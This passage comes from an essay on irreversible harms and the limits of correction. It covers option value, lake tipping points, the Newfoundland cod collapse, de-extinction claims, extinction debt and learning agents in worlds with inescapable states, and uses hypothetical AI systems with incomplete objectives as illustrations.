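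That result holds only if people can withdraw. If they cannot, full adoption loses 0.38 on average over the two periods, and with these numbers partial adoption is not worthwhile either. Gans's reversible case also assumes that the damage ends when adoption does. A vase broken by the household robot would not meet this condition, because it would stay broken after the robot was switched off. A developer who wants to deploy a system to learn about its harms therefore needs some reason to think that those harms will stop, or that people can repair them, once the system is off.

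Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about the risks over time, and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm can never reduce the scale of a technology and may care less about the harms than society does. The regulator caps how much the firm may scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows privately. The guarantee still holds if the firm scales up more slowly than the cap allows, because that keeps open the option of stopping at a lower level.

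Small trials are another way to learn without committing everything. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system needs a restricted trial, then use the results to choose whether to release or withdraw it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a company that can deploy AI now, wait, or pay for a pilot. In that model, the company learns nothing about its own organization by waiting, but can learn about it from a pilot at a limited cost. A trial can still miss a harm that takes years to develop. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, for example, some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology.

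### Attributes with no probability attached

A more serious limitation is that the planner has to know which quantity, θ, she is uncertain about and how likely its possible values are. Fisher and Hanemann gave the wild corn a 25% chance of being worth something and a range of values. An unmentioned attribute has no probability or range of values because nobody put it in the model.

If the planner had left wild plants out, her calculation would treat preservation as certain to be worth nothing in the second period, and the option value would fall from $328 million to about $39 million. The remaining $39 million allows for the chance that development itself makes a loss. The calculation would look just as careful as before, but it could not reveal the omission, because it includes only the uncertainties she already recognizes.

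The wild corn is one of the easier cases, because a planner in 1976 could have allowed for the grass without knowing that it existed. Botanists knew that unstudied plants sometimes prove valuable, so she could have had the area surveyed and guessed the chance of finding a useful one. She only had to think of the kind of thing that might be there. Designers of AI systems can sometimes do the same, for instance by allowing for the chance that users value a feature of a service that no one has measured. But they cannot do this for the many omissions that are of a kind no one has thought to consider.

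The OECD chapter argues that the approach can still help when the probabilities are unknown, provided that waiting may reveal them. If nothing can resolve the ignorance, waiting gains nothing. Someone who has overlooked an attribute can't tell whether waiting could resolve her ignorance. Fisher and Hanemann suggest another way to measure option value, which is to ask the planner what she would pay for better information. This has the same weakness, since she will think only of information about things she has already considered.

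### A general premium on flexibility

One reply is to give something up for flexibility without calculating exactly what that flexibility is worth. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, though not necessarily with money. Judge Richard Posner similarly argued that modest cuts in emissions now would make it cheaper to stop or slow warming later, if that proved necessary.

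This partly answers the problem of unmentioned attributes, because the premium depends on whether a change can be undone rather than on what people would lose by it. The designers of a land-management system could apply the premium to clearing any ancient woodland without knowing what lived there. They would only need to know that ancient woodland does not grow back. That is often easier to find out than everything people value about a wood, but the designers may also be wrong about what recovers.

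The principle does not determine how large the premium should be, which Sunstein says depends on the details. Without probabilities, people must use judgement to set it. A premium that is too low will not stop the last woodland from disappearing, and one that is too high will keep people from land they need.

Sunstein's objection to Rolston's rule, that precaution also has irreversible costs, applies here. If Mexican farmers had waited for botanists to finish their work, they would have permanently lost several harvests. The model includes that loss as the forgone first-period gain from development, but someone with only a vague preference for caution may overlook it.

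Under a ban on clearing land, farmers lose one harvest at a time, and lifting the ban stops the loss, whereas clearing the land may destroy a species in one season. This difference favours precaution in cases like the wild corn, but the argument is much weaker when delay causes deaths. If a hospital holds back a diagnostic system for a year to check for hidden harms, and the system would have caught cancers that doctors missed, some patients will die who would have lived, and lifting the restriction later cannot reverse those deaths.

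The premium can therefore favor either side of a decision. Sunstein quotes Fisher on climate policy, where uncertainty could be a reason either to delay spending on emission controls or to bring it forward. Sunstein answers that the choice depends on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side. That is sensible, but it requires regulators to make the estimates that the principle was supposed to let them do without.

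## Lakes and a cod fishery: damage that outlasts its cause

Regulators who pay extra to avoid irreversible changes first have to know which changes are irreversible. This was easy on the ten plots of land, because woodland, once lost, could never come back. Many natural systems are harder to judge because they recover from small amounts of damage, sometimes repeatedly, but stop recovering once the damage passes a certain level.

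Shallow lakes are a well-studied example. Phosphorus from farms and towns feeds algae in the water. A lake can take in more and more phosphorus for years and stay fairly clear, then turn green and murky. The phosphorus level at which this happens is a tipping point, beyond which a system moves by itself into a different lasting state. If people cut the pollution to just below that level, the lake stays murky. They have to cut it further to clear the water, a property called hysteresis.

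### The shallow lake model

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock used a simple model of such lakes in a 1999 article on managing pollution that may be irreversible. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, write it as one equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water, a is the inflow from outside, and b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, for instance through settling or outflow. The units are relative, so only comparisons between the numbers matter.

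The last term is the phosphorus that the lake bed releases, which creates a feedback. In clear water this release is tiny, about 0.01 when x is 0.1. As algae thicken, they block the light and the plants on the bottom die. The water fleas that lived among those plants and ate the algae disappear too. More phosphorus returns to the water and feeds more algae. The release then rises steeply before levelling off towards a maximum of 1.

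The value of b determines whether people can reverse the change. The release term is never steeper than about 0.65 (exactly 3√3/8). If b is above that, extra phosphorus always increases losses by more than it increases the release, so the lake's murkiness rises and falls smoothly with the inflow. If b is between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake can be either clear or murky at some inflows, depending on its history, but people can still clear a murky lake by cutting the inflow far enough. If b is below 0.5, a lake that has turned murky stays murky even with no inflow, because the release can replace up to half of the phosphorus in the water per unit of time, which is more than the lake loses.

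Mäler and colleagues mostly study b = 0.6. Applying their equation to b = 0.52 gives the resting levels of phosphorus below.

| Inflow a | Phosphorus in a lake that starts clear | Phosphorus in a lake that starts murky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 (it clears) |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.37 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 (it turns murky) | 1.47 |

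Suppose an AI system advises the farms around this lake, and its proxy objective includes crops but omits clear water. As the system recommends more fertilizer, the inflow of phosphorus rises from 0.02 to 0.07 and the level in the lake rises from 0.04 to 0.24. People reviewing the system as this happens would see a small, gradual harm. If they cut the fertilizer for a while to test whether the harm was reversible, the lake would recover completely, and they would reasonably conclude that they could deal with the problem later.

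When the phosphorus inflow reaches about 0.074, the lake's resting phosphorus level jumps from 0.31 to 1.44. Cutting the inflow back to 0.07 lowers that level only to 1.42. To restore the lake, people have to cut the inflow by nearly three quarters, to below about 0.020, and keep it there until the water clears. A small cut just before the tipping point would have kept the lake clear.

### Two lakes that look alike

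A second lake has b = 0.48. At an inflow of 0.04 its phosphorus settles at 0.11, compared with 0.09 in the first lake, so the two lakes look almost the same. This lake turns murky at an inflow of about 0.062. If the farms then stop using fertilizer altogether, phosphorus falls to 1.33 and stays there.

A revised objective that only limited fertilizer would never restore the second lake. Someone would have to do something else, such as remove phosphorus from the water until x fell below 0.75 with the inflow still at zero. Mäler and colleagues also mention changing the lake's fauna by releasing certain fish. If this raised b from 0.48 to 0.52, the lake would behave like the first one, and a large enough cut in fertilizer would clear it.

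People often don't know which kind of lake they have. Estimates of the model's parameters vary considerably between lakes, and a record from the clear years contains little information about the murky state. *Understanding, Predicting, and Managing Regime Shifts in Lakes* (2017) warns that statistical models fitted to historical data tend to underestimate the chance of such shifts. Managers should not use these models to conclude that irreversible change is very unlikely or that a change will be easy to reverse.

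Optimizing even the correct objective can bring a lake close to its tipping point. In their main example, Mäler and colleagues assume that people value both farming and clean water, and calculate that the best constant inflow is 0.1. The lake turns murky at 0.1021, only about 2% higher, and clears again only below 0.0898. A system that optimized this objective would be safe only if it knew the tipping point very accurately. If people value clean water little enough, though, the best choice is to let the lake turn murky and farm more intensively.

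Real lakes can behave much like the model. The Resilience Alliance, a research network, describes a lake, apparently Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a new wastewater plant cut external sources of phosphorus by 80% in 1973. In 1981 the lake was still starved of oxygen because its sediment was releasing phosphorus. The inflow can also be slow to fall, because farm soils can hold so much phosphorus that it keeps washing into a lake long after farmers change their methods. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, the water is unlikely to recover unless people greatly reduce erosion and find ways to lower the phosphorus in the soil.

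Mäler and colleagues suggest that the lake can represent many other ecological problems. A similar asymmetry may affect people's opinions, which can be easier to change than to change back.

### Newfoundland's northern cod

The management of the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador is a correction loop with a long record. Scientists estimate the size of the stock, the government sets a quota, and both revise their figures as new data come in. The quota corresponds to an AI system's objective.

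The stock had already declined and recovered once. European factory trawlers arrived in the 1960s, and catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, roughly three times the annual average of the 1950s. By 1978 the catch was 138,500 tonnes. Canada had by then taken control of the waters out to 200 miles, and the stock grew again through much of the 1980s. Judging from that episode, overfishing these cod looked like a reversible mistake.

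In Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy* (2025), Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at the fisheries department, says the first warnings came in the 1985 and 1986 assessments. Inshore fishers were having some of their worst summers in a generation, while offshore catches soared. The offshore catches were misleading. Erin Carruthers, a scientist with the fishers' union, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans (*Evidence*, 2024) that the remaining cod had crowded together, moved south and gone deeper. Fleets that found these crowds could keep their catch rates high while the stock collapsed, an effect called hyperstability.

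The government revised the quotas, but too little. Baird, Bishop and Murphy recount in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that in 1987 scientists projected a catch of 266,000 tonnes for the following year under the usual rule. In late 1988 they realized they had overestimated the stock. The same rule now implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the government set the quota at 235,000.

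A sudden cut of that size would have been painful, and the danger did not look immediate. The official *Report on the Status of Groundfish Stocks in the Canadian Northwest Atlantic* says there was "no apparent urgency" in 1987 to bring fishing down to the target in a single year. Managers therefore adopted a rule to approach the target gradually, and fishing pressure kept rising. According to U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, the stock was still expected around 1990 to grow if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes.

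On July 2, 1992, the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. It planned to reopen the fishery in two years, but in 1994 it extended the closure indefinitely. The total weight of adult cod reached its lowest point in 1995.

The 32-year closure stopped most of the harm. Small inshore fisheries continued in most years, but since 2004 fishing has killed less than about 5% of cod aged five and over each year. The stock still stayed very low through the 1990s, grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, and then levelled off until 2024.

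### Why the cod were slow to return

Scientists still disagree about how much of the collapse fishing caused. In its latest assessment, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that natural mortality rose so sharply around 1992–94 that only about 8% of adult cod would have survived a year even without fishing. Before that, at least two thirds would have. Carruthers objects that "natural" mortality in such a model includes every death the catch records don't explain, including unreported catches and fish that crews threw back dead. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) attributes the collapses to fishing and finds that the few remaining adults could still produce plenty of young.

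The department attributes the slow recovery mainly to a shortage of food. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and has not returned to its earlier numbers. In the department's model, the shortage of capelin accounts for most natural deaths of adult cod since 2010. Harp seals may also be slowing the recovery. Regular, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, find that capelin matter most for older cod and seals for younger ones. Rice adds that melting Arctic ice strengthened a cold current and made the whole area less productive.

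Another possibility is that the cod became too few to recover well, because in some species population growth per adult falls once numbers drop below a threshold. Biologists call this an Allee effect. Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, found strong evidence of one in a neighbouring stock off Newfoundland's south coast. The threshold was roughly 60,000 to 90,000 tonnes of adult fish, depending on the assumptions. The government closed that fishery for only three years, and catches then quickly returned to 1980s levels. In November 2026, Fagan reported in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* that the south-coast stock was smaller than ever, with no sign of recovery. The contrast with northern cod suggests that a long closure helps, although the two stocks may differ in other ways.

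In *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery* (2019), Sguotti, Otto and colleagues looked for hysteresis in 19 Atlantic cod stocks that had collapsed. Only two had fully recovered, six were recovering and eleven were still depleted. A model with abrupt jumps generally fitted the data better than smooth models, and in most stocks sea temperature seemed to determine whether a jump was possible. For northern cod, however, fishing was a significant predictor and temperature was not. Sguotti and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical fit cannot identify the biological cause.

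It is uncertain whether northern cod shows hysteresis in the strict sense. In the lake model, the same inflow can produce a clear lake or a murky one with all other conditions equal. Off Newfoundland, fishing fell far below its earlier level, but the food supply and the water had also changed. The stock may have recovered slowly because the ocean now supports fewer cod, whatever their history. If so, tighter quotas would protect the remaining fish but not restore their earlier abundance. If the stock was stuck below a threshold, a long enough closure might eventually raise it above that threshold. Under either explanation, correcting the quota was not enough to restore the stock quickly.

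### The reopening and the latest assessment

In June 2024 the fisheries minister reopened the commercial fishery with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* reports that the department had advised keeping the moratorium, while political advisers argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*.

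The reopening followed a change in how the department judged the stock. The department counts a stock as critically depleted when it falls below a limit, which is set by estimating what the stock can sustain. George Rose, a fisheries scientist, told the parliamentary committee that the limit for northern cod had been above 800,000 tonnes as recently as 2023, and that the department then cut it to somewhat above 300,000. He said the cod were no longer classed as critically depleted because of this cut.

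The July 2026 assessment estimates the stock at 542,000 tonnes of adult fish, with a 95% range of 423,000 to 696,000. That is 2.3 times the current limit of about 240,000 tonnes, and the department gives a 70% probability that the stock is in its "Healthy Zone". Under a limit of 800,000 tonnes, the same stock would still be classed as critically depleted. The department acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve from one assessment to the next by more than the amount of fish alone would justify.

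Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) goes further and denies that the amount of cod has meaningfully increased. This seems too strong, since the latest assessment shows adult cod increasing by about 60% between 2024 and 2026. But the estimates are not very stable. The previous assessment put the stock at about 524,000 tonnes in January 2025, and the new one revises that to 449,000. The department also left out fish-tagging data from 2020 onwards because they conflicted with the surveys and catch records, and it does not yet know why they conflict.

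Rice defends a lower limit, arguing that the old rebuilding target is no longer attainable in today's ocean. He may be right, and an unreachable target is of little use for setting quotas. But lowering the limit does not restore the stock, which Rice notes once exceeded 1.1 million tonnes. Someone who looked only at the official label would conclude that the correction was complete.

The risks of the new quotas also look modest. In the department's scenario closest to the 2026 quota, people remove about 64,000 tonnes a year. The stock then has a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026 and a 5% chance of being in the critical zone. With no fishing, the chance of decline is still 21%. These figures assume that capelin stay at their recent levels, but the department says future levels are hard to predict.

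### Coral reefs

Scientists also disagree about whether coral reefs have passed a tipping point. The 2025 Global Tipping Points report, led by researchers at the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water reefs are already crossing theirs. It put the threshold at about 1.2°C of global warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C, and current warming at about 1.4°C. It also concluded that reefs will survive on a meaningful scale only if temperatures come back down.

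Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, agrees that reefs are declining but argues that their fate is less certain. He points to evidence that corals can adapt, and thinks some reefs could remain viable at 2°C of warming. He also worries that people will give up on reefs if they hear that the tipping point has passed. If he is right about adaptation, giving up would be a serious mistake, because local people can still help reefs by reducing pollution and overfishing.

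### Early warning signals

One method of detecting a tipping point in advance relies on the fact that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. In the lake with b = 0.52, a small extra dose of phosphorus falls by half in about 1.6 units of time when the inflow is 0.02, and in about 7.2 when the inflow is 0.07. Because the disturbances last longer, they overlap, so measurements of the lake swing more widely and each one resembles the last more closely. Scientists can look for both changes without knowing the equation.

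Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six indicators on a more detailed lake model to see which would give people enough time to act. The best used the rapid fluctuations in the data, and it worked even with incomplete information about the lake. They also stress that how early a warning must come depends on how quickly the system responds to a change in management. Five years' warning might be enough for a town that can upgrade its sewage works in two, but it would be of little use to farmers whose soil will release phosphorus for decades.

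Such signals can also give false alarms. A lake's measurements may swing more widely because storms have become more violent, even if the lake is nowhere near a threshold. When few systems are in danger, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 5 lakes out of 100 are close to tipping, and an indicator detects 4 of them but also goes off for a fifth of the other 95. It will give 4 correct warnings and 19 false ones. People could reasonably respond to each warning by using less fertilizer for a year, but few governments would close a fishery that employs 30,000 people on evidence that is wrong about five times out of six.

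A lake can also tip without much warning. At an inflow of 0.07, the lake with b = 0.52 has a stable phosphorus level of 0.24, but a single storm that raised the level above 0.40 would turn it murky, even though the steady inflow was still below the tipping point of 0.074. At an inflow of 0.02, the same lake could recover from a surge that took it to 0.9. The northern cod had a different problem, because the offshore catch rates that people were watching stayed high while the stock declined.

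A margin of safety is therefore more dependable than a warning, at least where people know that a threshold may exist. If the people around a lake think b could be 0.48 or 0.52, they can cap the inflow at 0.05 and keep the water clear in both cases, barring a very large surge. The cap reduces their harvest every year, and if b is 0.52, part of that loss is unnecessary. They could find out by letting the inflow rise until the water turned cloudy, but if b is 0.48, cutting the fertilizer afterwards would not make the lake clear again.

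## Extinct species and what de-extinction brings back

People could still treat the water in the lake that stayed murky even without fertilizer, but an extinct species leaves no population to rebuild, so extinction is the usual example of an irreversible change. In April 2025, the Texas company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had reversed an extinction. How far that claim is true depends on what people want back and on what survived of the species.

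### Three methods and what each one needs

Back-breeding needs living animals that still carry the extinct species' traits. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in the 17th century, but its large size, forward-facing horns and aggression survive in different modern breeds. Breeders can mate cattle that show these traits until the traits appear together in one herd. The German zoo directors Lutz and Heinz Heck began doing this in the 1920s. Shapiro (2016), in *Pathways to de-extinction*, notes that their cattle look primitive but lack some of the aurochs' distinctive features. Even if breeders reproduced every feature, the genes producing them might differ from those of the aurochs.

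Cloning needs an intact cell, and cells decay quickly after death. Scientists put the nucleus of a body cell, which holds nearly all of an animal's DNA, into an emptied egg from a related species, and a surrogate mother carries the embryo. They tried this with the bucardo, a wild goat of the Pyrenees, using frozen skin cells from Celia, the last one. One kid was born in 2003, but it had a deformed lung and died within minutes. Shapiro puts the average success rate of cloning at under 5%. When she wrote, the longest-frozen animals to have yielded healthy clones were mice frozen for 16 years.

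Genome editing needs only readable DNA from the extinct species and a close living relative. Scientists sequence DNA from old bones or skins, compare it with the relative's genome, change selected stretches in the relative's cells and then clone those cells. DNA lasts far longer than cells, and scientists have sequenced the genome of a horse that died 700,000 years ago. But old DNA comes in short fragments, and scientists can place them only by matching them to the relative's genome. For the Christmas Island rat, which died out around 1900, *Mapping the Genomic Limits of De-Extinction* found that about 3.4% of the genome could not be recovered even with the black rat as a guide. There is also a great deal to edit, since the genomes of mammoths and Asian elephants differ at about 1.4 million places.

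### Colossal's dire wolves

The dire wolf was a large American predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Scientists at Colossal Biosciences read its genome from a tooth and an ear bone, made 20 edits across 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and cloned those cells using dog eggs and surrogate dogs. Two males, Romulus and Remus, were born in October 2024, and a third animal, Khaleesi, in January 2025. The company's *Colossal Announces World's First De-Extinction* (2025) called the dire wolf "the world's first successfully de-extincted animal".

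The genomes of dire wolves and grey wolves differ by about 12 million letters, according to Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to 'De-extinct' Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started*. Colossal says that 15 of its 20 edits match dire wolf sequences, while the others use variants found in grey wolves. If each of the 15 changed a single letter, they removed about one in every 800,000 differences. That ratio somewhat understates the edits' effect, since Colossal chose ones that affect visible traits and many of the other differences may do little. But nobody knows which differences matter, and there is no living dire wolf for comparison. Tom Gilbert, a geneticist who advises Colossal, thinks the real animal looked more like a slightly larger coyote than a big white wolf.

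The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which assesses the status of the world's species, already had rules for such projects. Its Species Survival Commission's *Guiding Principles on Creating Proxies of Extinct Species for Conservation Benefit* (2016) start from the view that no current method can produce a faithful replica. Under these principles, the legitimate aim is a "proxy", a functional equivalent that can restore ecological processes lost with the original species.

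Eleven days after Colossal's announcement, the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group replied that the three animals were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. Its *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) found no evidence that the animals differed in form from grey wolves or resembled dire wolves. The dire wolf's prey, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, is extinct, and grey wolves now fill the dire wolf's niche. The group praised the cell technique as a significant breakthrough and thought gene editing might help small, inbred populations of living species.

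Colossal has described the animals inconsistently. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* takes its title from a remark by Shapiro, who had become the company's chief scientist in 2024. Yet Colossal Biosciences' *Is Colossal's Dire Wolf Really a Dire Wolf?* answers yes, arguing that biologists have no single definition of a species, which is true, and that the animals have the traits that defined the dire wolf. In *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux "dire wolves"*, the biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) objects that anyone could pass a test of appearance by breeding a big white dog. Coyne is openly hostile to the company, but the objection is sound. A loose enough definition of the species turns a loss into a recovery on paper, much as the lower limit did for northern cod.

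On December 1, 2026, Colossal announced two more pups, Baer and Ghost. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals* (2026) reports that the five animals come from only two grey wolves, both male. Khaleesi turned out to have male chromosomes and no working ovaries, so none of the five can bear young. The company hopes eventually to have a self-sustaining population, ideally founded on DNA from 50 wolves, but plans to keep the animals on reserves and never release them.

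### Ferrets, rhinoceroses and frozen cells

People can recover much more when someone has stored living cells. The black-footed ferret, a North American predator that depends on prairie dogs, had been presumed extinct for two years when a ranch dog in Wyoming brought home a dead one in 1981. The carcass led biologists to the last wild colony, near Meeteetse (*A ranch dog in Wyoming brought home a dead animal in 1981*, 2026). For decades, every ferret born in the recovery programme descended from seven animals.

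Seven founders are enough to restore a population's numbers but not its genetic variety. Each animal carries two copies of every gene, so seven unrelated animals carry 14. If a variant made up one in twenty copies of a gene in the original population, the chance that all seven founders lacked it is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. With 50 founders, the chance would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The ferrets therefore probably lost around half of their variants of that rarity, and breeding among the descendants could not have restored them.

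Biologists had also frozen ferret cells in 1988. Clones grown from those cells have restored some of the lost genes, according to iXBT Live's *Почти все живые черноногие хорьки происходят от семи животных* (2026). Freezing the cells made an otherwise permanent loss of diversity partly reversible, but it could not protect the ferrets' habitat. *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse* (Koshmrl, 2026) reports that searchers recently found no ferrets where the species had been rediscovered, mainly because of plague and a drought that reduced the prairie dogs.

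The northern white rhinoceros is functionally extinct, meaning that any survivors cannot sustain the population by breeding. *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* (Turner, Keyte and colleagues, 2025), a review written largely by Colossal staff, explains that frozen sperm exists but usable eggs are lacking. Researchers hope to make eggs by turning body cells into stem cells, which can become many kinds of tissue, and then guiding the stem cells to become eggs. So far they have produced cells resembling the precursors of eggs and sperm. If they succeed, they could fertilize the eggs with the stored sperm and implant the embryos in surrogates. Unlike a clone, each calf would have a new combination of its parents' genes, but it could not carry a gene variant that is missing from every stored sample.

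Freezing cells preserves the option of using them later. *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (Phelan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the US Fish and Wildlife Service had joined with Colossal to bank genetic material from endangered species. The IUCN SSC supports careful storage but warns of moral hazard, since people may make less effort to save a species if they expect a later generation to revive it. Overstating what a remedy can do can therefore cause losses that being frank about its limits would have prevented.

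### The separate losses within an extinction

In *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, Davinack and Daniels (2026) argue that "restoring a species" covers several goals, and that success at one does not imply success at the others. The table adapts their list and adds learned behaviour.

| What people lose | What must survive | What they could get back in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequence | A frozen cell, or old DNA and a close relative | Nearly all of it from a cell, much of it from old DNA |
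| Genetic diversity | Cells or specimens from many individuals | Only the variants in those samples |
| Learned behaviour | Living animals that know it | Nothing, except what later animals work out for themselves |
| Ecological role | Suitable habitat and an animal that can do the job | Sometimes most of it |
| Lineage | A living member, an embryo or a living cell | Nothing once all of these are gone |

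De-extinction can recover only the genetic diversity present in the surviving samples. Museums hold 13 pups, preserved in alcohol, of the thylacine, a striped Australian marsupial that hunters wiped out. *Why the controversy over de-extinction risks missing the point* (Dotson, 2026) reports that one of these pups yielded enough material to map the genome. Because the map comes from a single animal, it doesn't show the variety within the species.

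Learned behaviour can be lost even when a species' genes are preserved. If the cloned bucardo had lived, goats would have raised it, because no bucardos were left. A northern white rhinoceros calf could still learn from an adult of its own kind, but only if it were born before the last adult died, and freezing cells does not extend that deadline. The loss matters more for species that learn more from their elders.

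A lineage is a line of descent through populations over time. Colossal's animals descend from grey wolves, and still would if scientists changed all 12 million letters. Better editing can therefore recover more of a sequence but not a lineage. Cloning from a frozen cell does keep a direct connection to the old population, and Davinack and Daniels liken growing a frozen embryo to delayed reproduction. They acknowledge that this blurs the line between survival and extinction. If a species exists only in a freezer, it may be unclear whether its lineage has been lost yet.

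### Is a functional substitute good enough?

Shapiro argued in 2016 that conservation does not need exact copies of extinct species. Elephants engineered to survive Siberian winters could graze and spread nutrients as mammoths once did, and the grassland would benefit whatever their ancestry. If people miss the mammoth because of what it did for the landscape, a substitute could restore most of what they lost.

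The argument from function is a good one for substitutes but a weaker one for de-extinction. The IUCN principles recommend considering living species first, because moving an existing animal is usually easier, cheaper and more predictable than creating a new one. If a living grazer could do the mammoth's job, function would be no reason to engineer an elephant. People who would still want the elephant must value something else, such as its appearance or its connection to the past.

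The dire wolf project does badly by either standard, since its animals do not continue the lineage and perform no ecological role because they live behind a fence. Shapiro herself wrote in 2015 that successful de-extinction requires a wild population, though she now counts the dire wolves as an example of it.

On the opposing view, the original had a value that no substitute can have, which is the uniqueness that Sunstein distinguished from lost flexibility. Many people would object to a proposal to kill every wild ferret and replace it with an engineered copy that behaved identically, even if the killing were painless. A sceptic might reply that ancestry cannot matter if nobody could detect the difference, but these people would not be confused about the facts. They care about the animals' history as well as their traits, as the vase's owner does.

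Ancestry seems to be only part of what people value about a species. A diverse, free-living population of exact copies would restore most of what people miss about a lost species, and it would be odd to refuse one because of its descent. No current method comes close to producing one. The choice of what to value about a species also affects how designers write an AI system's objective. If a system that manages land counts only ecological functions, nothing in its objective favors saving a species when another could perform the same functions at lower cost.

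### Extinction debt

A species can be doomed long before its last member dies. Clearing part of a forest may leave a population with too little habitat to replace itself, so it dwindles for decades. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for future extinctions that past damage has made likely.

Suppose a land-management system clears part of a woodland that supports 1,000 birds of a species found nowhere else. In the woodland that remains, deaths outnumber births and the population shrinks by 5% a year. About 774 birds are left after five years, 100 after 45 years and 10 after 90, and the last one dies after roughly 135. A reviewer who checked only whether each species still existed would record no loss for more than a century. Banning further clearance in the first year would not save the birds, because the clearance already done would keep deaths above births.

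People can cancel the debt by restoring enough habitat in time. If new woodland takes 60 years to become usable, they must plant it by about year 75, when about 21 birds are still alive. After that, replanting alone comes too late, even though some birds are still living in the wood. Real populations this small often die out sooner, through a bad winter or inbreeding, so the deadline would probably be earlier. Captive breeding or frozen cells could extend it, as they did for the ferrets, but only if someone recognized the danger while there were still birds to catch.

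## Learning agents in worlds with inescapable states

Once too few woodland birds remained for replanting to save them, nothing the land managers could do would prevent extinction. Learning theorists call such a situation a trap. They have studied what an agent can safely learn when its world contains traps and nobody has told it where they are. Much like people in the correction loop, an agent learning by trial and error takes an action, observes the result and adjusts, so it depends just as heavily on surviving its mistakes.

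### Markov decision processes

Most of this work uses a model called a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually starts without knowing the probabilities or the rewards, and has to find a good policy by acting.

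A process is communicating if, for any two states, some policy can take the agent from one to the other. A cleaning robot on a single flat floor is in such a process because it can always drive back to where it was. A weakly communicating process may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. Yu and Heidt (2026) explain in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that the agent can always undo a mistake in both kinds of process.

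Multichain processes are the general case. An agent following a fixed policy in one may settle in one of several separate regions, some better than others. If the process is not also weakly communicating, the agent may be unable to get from a bad region to a good one. For example, a robot may drive down a slope that is too steep for it to climb back up. The ten plots of land form a communicating process if woodland can grow back. With the ratchet, land that has gone from (5, 5) to (6, 4) can never return, so the process is multichain.

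Yu and Heidt give algorithms that learn the best long-run policy in a multichain process, but these require advance knowledge of which states each action can lead to, though not the probabilities. They may also need a simulator or several separate runs, because a run that enters a closed region provides no more data about anything outside it. An agent with a single run in an unfamiliar world lacks both the advance knowledge and these other sources of data.

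### Heaven or Hell

Theorists measure how well an agent learns by its regret, which is the expected total reward of a reference policy minus the agent's own expected total reward. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps, T, grows. For instance, if regret equals the square root of T, it is 100 after 10,000 steps (0.01 per step) and 1,000 after a million steps (0.001 per step).

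*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why no algorithm can achieve this in every world. The agent starts in a state with two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0. It can never leave either one, and it can't tell from the starting state which action leads where.

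Suppose the agent goes left with probability q. If Heaven is on the left, its expected regret is (1 − q)(T − 1). If Heaven is on the right, its expected regret is q(T − 1). These add up to T − 1, so in at least one of the two worlds the agent's expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Its average regret per step in that world therefore stays at about one half or more, however long it runs. No algorithm can avoid this, because the agent gets no evidence about where Heaven is until it has made an irreversible choice.

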